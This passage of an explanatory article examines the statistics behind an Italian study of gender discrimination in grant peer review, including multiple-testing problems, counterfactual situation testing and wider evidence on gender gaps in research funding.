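| R3 | −0.86 (1.22) | 0.48 | Not significant | 0.07 |
| R4 | −1.20 (0.63) | 0.06 | 99% | 0.005 |

None of the printed coefficients and standard errors gives the significance level claimed for it. The paper does not name its test, but it may have used a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without gender. This test is often more reliable with Firth regression and can give a smaller p-value, which could explain the levels claimed for R1 and R4. It seems less likely to explain the level for R2, where a likelihood-ratio test with gender alone gives a p-value of about 0.15.

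In R1, men led eight of the 33 proposals, including the only two that passed. If the two passes were assigned at random, the exact test gives the probability that both would go to men as (8/33) × (7/32) = 0.053. No other division of the two passes could have given a lower value. The same is true of R2 and R3, where men also led every proposal that passed. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, call a pattern "untestable" if even the most extreme possible result would not be significant. R1, R2 and R3 are all untestable at the 0.05 level.

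### Testing a pattern on the data that suggested it

These p-values would be valid if the groups had been chosen before anyone looked at the decisions. But Romei and colleagues found the groups by looking for women whose male neighbours had passed more often, then used the same decisions to test whether men in those groups had passed more often. Choosing groups this way makes a positive result more likely even if gender played no role.

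Testing more candidates also lets more false patterns pass. In an example from Hämäläinen and Webb, about 5,000 of 100,000 false patterns pass a test at the 0.05 level. The ten best models in the Pisa study contain more than 8,000 rules and end branches, or nearly 1,600 without the largest tree in each program. Many are empty, overlap or describe women without the label, so the effective number of candidates is unknown, but it is surely more than four. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. R4 would remain significant at the 0.05 level with up to nine candidates. The other three rules are not significant even without the correction.

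Specialists in auditing algorithms now treat this as a central problem. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) calls it "hardly surprising" to find some disparity when one compares many groups on several measures. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), Tang, Xie and colleagues flag groups with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. Applied to the four exact p-values alone, ignoring the other candidates, the procedure would keep only R4.

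R4 is thus the strongest of the four, but the claim that bias was greater in R4 than in P2 as a whole needs a different test. In the rest of P2, women's odds of passing were about half of men's. With the same odds in R4, women would have been expected to get three or four of its 17 passes, and would have got one or none about 8 percent of the time. That figure does not allow for R4 having been found by a search. R4 may well be just a part of P2 where the general gap happened to look larger.

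A standard safeguard is to keep some of the data out of the search. In the version Hämäläinen and Webb describe, the analyst splits the data in two, searches one part for patterns, and tests the most promising ones on the other, correcting only for the number of patterns tested there. This reduces statistical power. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) points out that each pattern then has only about half as many cases, so some real patterns become undetectable.

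Splitting the proposals between the search and the test would have greatly weakened the test, because so few passed. R1 and R2 had two passes each, so an even split would leave about one from each for the test. Half of R4 would contain about 100 proposals and eight passes. If all eight went to men, the exact p-value would be about 0.03, but if one went to a woman, it would rise to 0.16. Using the reviewers' scores might have helped, because the pass-or-fail outcome counts a proposal with 39 points as a failure just like one with 20.

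Data from a second call would be better still, because the analyst could fix the four rules in advance and test them on new decisions. The ministry's 2010 call was an obvious candidate, but it required at least two reviewers per project. The case for R4 in particular would have been much stronger if the gaps had persisted under that procedure, but if they had disappeared, it would have been hard to tell whether they had arisen by chance or the new procedure had removed them.

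## Later work on the method and on gender in grant decisions, 2013 to 2026

Romei, Ruggieri and Turini wanted others to be able to repeat what they had done with the Italian data, so they turned it into a general procedure. Ruggieri and Turini summarised it in 2016 in four steps:

1. Prepare the data. The analyst builds a table with one row per person, containing the protected trait, the decision and the control variables. Records often omit traits such as race, so someone may have to survey the people concerned.
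2. Analyse risk differences. The analyst computes diff as in the 2011 algorithm, and can repeat the exercise for combined groups such as young women.
3. Extract a model. The analyst sets the threshold and trains a classifier on the resulting labels.
4. Examine and validate the rules. The analyst ranks the rules, studies the few that time and money allow, and checks them with regression and against the law.

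Software can measure the distances and train the classifier, but people have to decide which control variables a funder may lawfully consider and how many neighbours to use. Ruggieri and Turini want laws or regulators to guide the choice of threshold. Experts must also decide which rules to investigate further and whether those rules have a lawful explanation, as R3 may. Ruggieri and Turini's main lesson from the Italian case was that an algorithm needs a structured process and a solid legal and ethical grounding. Otherwise, they thought, lawyers, regulators and civil rights groups would not accept the results.

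They also wanted analysts to repeat steps with other settings until meaningful patterns emerged. Each repetition increases the number of candidate patterns, which was already a problem for R1 to R4. None of the four steps tests the final rules on new data.

### The causal objection

Situation testing compares a woman with men who have the same record. Critics such as the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann object that gender may have affected the record itself. If women get less time for research, a woman and a man with 12 papers each have not had the same chances, and treating them as equals ignores the earlier disadvantage. Zhang, Wu and Wu brought causal inference into situation testing in 2016, but Alvarez and Ruggieri still group that method with the original because both change a person's gender and keep everything else the same.

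Alvarez and Ruggieri's method, counterfactual situation testing, compares a woman with men who resemble the man she would have been. In their example, an invented bank that looks only at salary and account balance turns down a woman who earns $35,000. The 2011 method would compare her with men who also earn about $35,000. But in this example, being a woman lowers a person's salary, and she would have earned $50,796 as a man, so the new method compares her with men who earn about that much.

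This figure comes from a causal model, a set of equations for how gender affects the other variables. In simplified form, the equation for salary is

salary = *U* − penalty × *woman*

Here *woman* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and *U* stands for everything else that affects the person's salary. The calculation goes like this:

1. Work out *U* from the woman's actual salary. With a penalty of $15,796, *U* is 35,000 + 15,796 = 50,796.
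2. Change *woman* from 1 to 0.
3. Recalculate her salary, and then her balance, which depends partly on salary.

The algorithm then computes diff in the usual way, except that the *k* men are those closest to her recalculated finances.

This woman would not count as a victim of discrimination under either method. The bank approves a loan when the salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000. Her total is under $75,000 and her male counterpart's is about $120,000, so the bank would turn down men like him too. Changing the comparison matters only for women nearer the cutoff.

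### What the extra cases are

Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both methods on 5,000 simulated applicants to this bank, 1,712 of them women. They also tried them on the real records of 21,790 American law school applicants, with an invented admission rule that accepted 2.3 percent. The table shows how many people had a diff above zero with *k* = 15, and how many of those results were statistically significant.

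| Data and protected group | 2011 method | Significant | Counterfactual method | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated loans, women | 55 | 44 | 288 | 272 |
| Law school, non-white applicants | 33 | 28 | 256 | 244 |
| Law school, women | 77 | 57 | 78 | 43 |

The 2011 method found 55 cases among the loans even though the bank ignores gender. A man and a woman with the same salary and balance always get the same answer, so perfect matching would give every woman a diff of zero. The cases come from imperfect matches around the cutoff. The matched women's average salary and balance add up to about $224,800 under the bank's formula, just too little for a loan, and the matched men's to about $227,900, just enough. Close matches were harder to find in the Pisa study, which had more than 20 characteristics instead of two and fewer than 2,000 proposals in each program, so some of its "discriminated"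 labels may have arisen in the same way.

The other 233 loan cases reflect the penalty that Alvarez and Ruggieri built into the simulation. In these cases, the total averages about $210,000 for the women and about $240,000 for the men chosen for comparison.

In the law school data, the new method found nearly eight times as many cases by race as the old one, but almost the same number by gender. The causal model gives race a much stronger influence than gender on grades and test scores, so the number of cases depends largely on the model's assumptions. The comparison for gender also changes with the number of neighbours, *k*. The new method found fewer significant cases than the old one with 15 neighbours, but more with 100 (221 against 124).

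Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that nobody can check such a model against a known truth. They treat it as a view of the problem agreed on by the people involved, and leave open what to do when several models seem acceptable. They designed the method for indirect discrimination under EU law, where a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A bank could still defend its use of salary as a business need. Alvarez and Ruggieri also admit that looking for such discrimination in a setting known to be biased can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

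For the Italian call, the obvious candidate for this adjustment is the number of publications. Suppose a causal model implied that a woman with 12 publications would have had 15 as a man. The algorithm would then compare her with men who had about 15. The Italian data cannot justify the three extra papers, because they don't show whether men's longer lists came from better opportunities, their choice of field or something else. The adjustment might not change much anyway. In the Pisa regressions, publications had almost no relationship with passing peer review, so men with 15 papers probably passed about as often as similar men with 12.

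### Difference, disparity and bias

The two methods test for different kinds of unfairness, and the definitions in Traag and Waltman's *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) help to separate them. Traag and Waltman call any observed gap between men and women a difference. A bias is an unjustified direct causal effect of gender. A disparity is a direct or indirect causal effect of gender that includes at least one unjustified link. They regard what counts as justified as an ethical question that data cannot settle.

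Reviewing is biased against women if reviewers mark a proposal down because a woman leads it. If universities unfairly give women less time for research, and reviewers then reward publications equally for both sexes, the reviewing is unbiased but there is still a disparity in funding. The 2011 method tests for bias in the decision itself, while the counterfactual version also detects disparities that began earlier. These disparities may need a different remedy, since retraining reviewers would not correct unequal research time.

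Traag and Waltman also show why it is hard to isolate bias by controlling for a variable like publications. Suppose ability improves both a person's publication record and their proposals, and women have had less time to publish. A woman with 20 papers will, on average, be more able than a man with 20, so fair reviewers should score her proposal higher. Reviewers who give both the same score are biased against her, but a regression that controls for publications will show no gap. Without the control, the regression mixes any bias in reviewing with the effects of unequal research time. Matching on publications has the same problem. In the Italian data, where women did worse than men even after matching, this mechanism would make the measured gap understate the bias, though other unrecorded differences could make it too large.

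### Success rates across funders

A meta-analysis published in 2023 pooled 55 sources with data from 1975 to 2020. Success rates were available for almost 1.3 million applications, and men's were 1 percentage point higher than women's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 points in men's favour to 1 point in women's. Women who reapplied had a success rate 9 points lower than men who reapplied, though this figure is based on only seven samples. Ginther (2022) found few signs of a disadvantage for women in the United States, where they were more likely than men to win grants from the National Science Foundation and as likely as men to win them from the National Institutes of Health. In the 28 countries of the European Union, women were 3 percent less likely than men to get funding.

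In 2026, the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) published a study, led by Traag, of more than 70,000 applications to 43 programmes run by eight funders. It found no clear evidence of a systematic gender difference in success rates, although women made up only 36 percent of applicants.

Traag explains in *We found no gender differences in research funding rates* that equal rates do not rule out bias. If universities set a higher bar for hiring women, the women who become eligible for grants will on average be better qualified than the men. In a hypothetical case, fair reviewers might fund 25 percent of these women and 20 percent of the men, while biased reviewers might fund 20 percent of each, so the bias in hiring would hide the bias in review. Traag adds that researchers cannot tell from the data whether this is happening, because they have no direct measure of quality and substitutes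 such as citations may also be biased. RoRI therefore advises against gender-based corrections to funding decisions and recommends looking at hiring, parental leave and early careers instead. The 2023 meta-analysis was less cautious and took similar success rates to imply that there was no bias in this outcome.

A gender gap in funding can also arise without biased reviewers. In the Villum Experiment, a Danish funding scheme, reviewers don't know who the applicants are and don't discuss proposals with each other. Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025), in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, still found a small but consistent gap in favour of men among 2,041 applications, concentrated in the life sciences panel. The gap disappeared when they adjusted for field and for the shortage of highly experienced women among applicants. *Female-dominated disciplines have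 lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates* reports that both sexes have less success in fields with more women, a pattern that can produce Simpson's paradox in pooled figures. The Pisa regressions distinguished only three broad research areas, so differences between fields within each area could still have affected their results.

### How the selection works

How a funder judges applications may affect the gender gap. Galey (2019), in *Gender funding gap grows when research pitches get personal*, describes a study of nearly 24,000 applications to Canada's main public funder of health research. Women did worse relative to men when reviewers focused on the scientist than when they focused on the proposed science. The Italian call falls between the two approaches, since reviewers saw the principal investigator's CV but mostly scored the project.

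Interviews may also contribute to unequal results. When the Research Council of Norway removed the compulsory interview from its programme for young researchers in 2020, women's success rate rose slightly relative to men's. RoRI suggests that interviews and the travel they require are harder for people with children or other care duties, who are more often women. The evidence is weak because it comes from one programme and the change coincided with the start of the pandemic, which affected both travel and care. Women also did worse than men in the P2 interviews in Italy, but only 31 women were interviewed, so this result adds little support.

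Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2025), in *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review*, used language models to classify the sentences in 39,280 review reports for the Swiss National Science Foundation. After adjusting for factors such as career stage and field, they found that the share of positive sentences was 0.50 percentage points higher for women applicants than for men, and the share of negative sentences was 0.46 points lower. Reports averaged 33 sentences, so the difference in positive sentences amounts to about one extra in every six reports. An earlier analysis of the same funder's scores, which they cite, found that male reviewers gave men higher scores. Müller and colleagues could not examine whether the difference in tone affected funding.

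### From the average to a single call

The Italian call is compatible with an average gap of zero across funders. R4 had 201 proposals and a gap of 11 percentage points in pass rates, but adding a group like it to RoRI's 70,000 applications would change the overall gap by only about 0.03 points. Individual samples in the 2023 meta-analysis ranged from 17 points in men's favour to 5 points in women's, so P2's gap of 4.5 points at peer review isn't unusual.

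The date of the call also matters. Van den Besselaar, Möller and colleagues (2024), in *Gender bias in grant allocation shows a decline over time*, compared funding decisions from several decades, in most cases controlling for measures of merit. Men had the advantage in seven of nine cases from the 2000s. In the eight cases from the 2020s, men had the advantage in three and women in four. Most of these gaps were not statistically significant, and van den Besselaar and colleagues warn that small samples may have hidden real effects. Even so, an average based largely on later calls is a poor guide to a call from 2008.

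Gaps also go in both directions within a single institution or funder. In a German experiment that van den Besselaar and colleagues describe, six panels gave men higher scores and two gave women higher scores, while the funding decisions were neutral overall. *Unpacking gender disparities in grant-seeking behavior at the University of Cambridge*, an analysis of 18,583 applications from 2015 to 2023, likewise found no consistent gap overall but gaps in favour of men or women in particular disciplines and at particular career stages. Such results make it plausible that an average could hide groups in which women did worse, which the Pisa researchers were looking for. They also make finding such a group less impressive, because a search for one will succeed even if the groups favouring men and those favouring women balance out.

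How far the average should affect the interpretation of a particular result depends on how precise that result is. Suppose, for illustration, that the true gap varies from call to call around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the log odds. The best estimate for one call is then its own coefficient multiplied by

0.3² / (0.3² + *s*²)

where *s* is the coefficient's standard error. In P2, *s* was 0.30, so the coefficient of −0.87 shrinks by half, and the estimate of women's odds of passing moves from 0.42 to 0.65 times men's. Applying the same formula to R1, where *s* was 1.40, moves the estimate from 0.19 to 0.93, almost no gap, even before any allowance for the search that found the group. If true gaps varied much less between calls, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate for P2 would be 0.92 as well.
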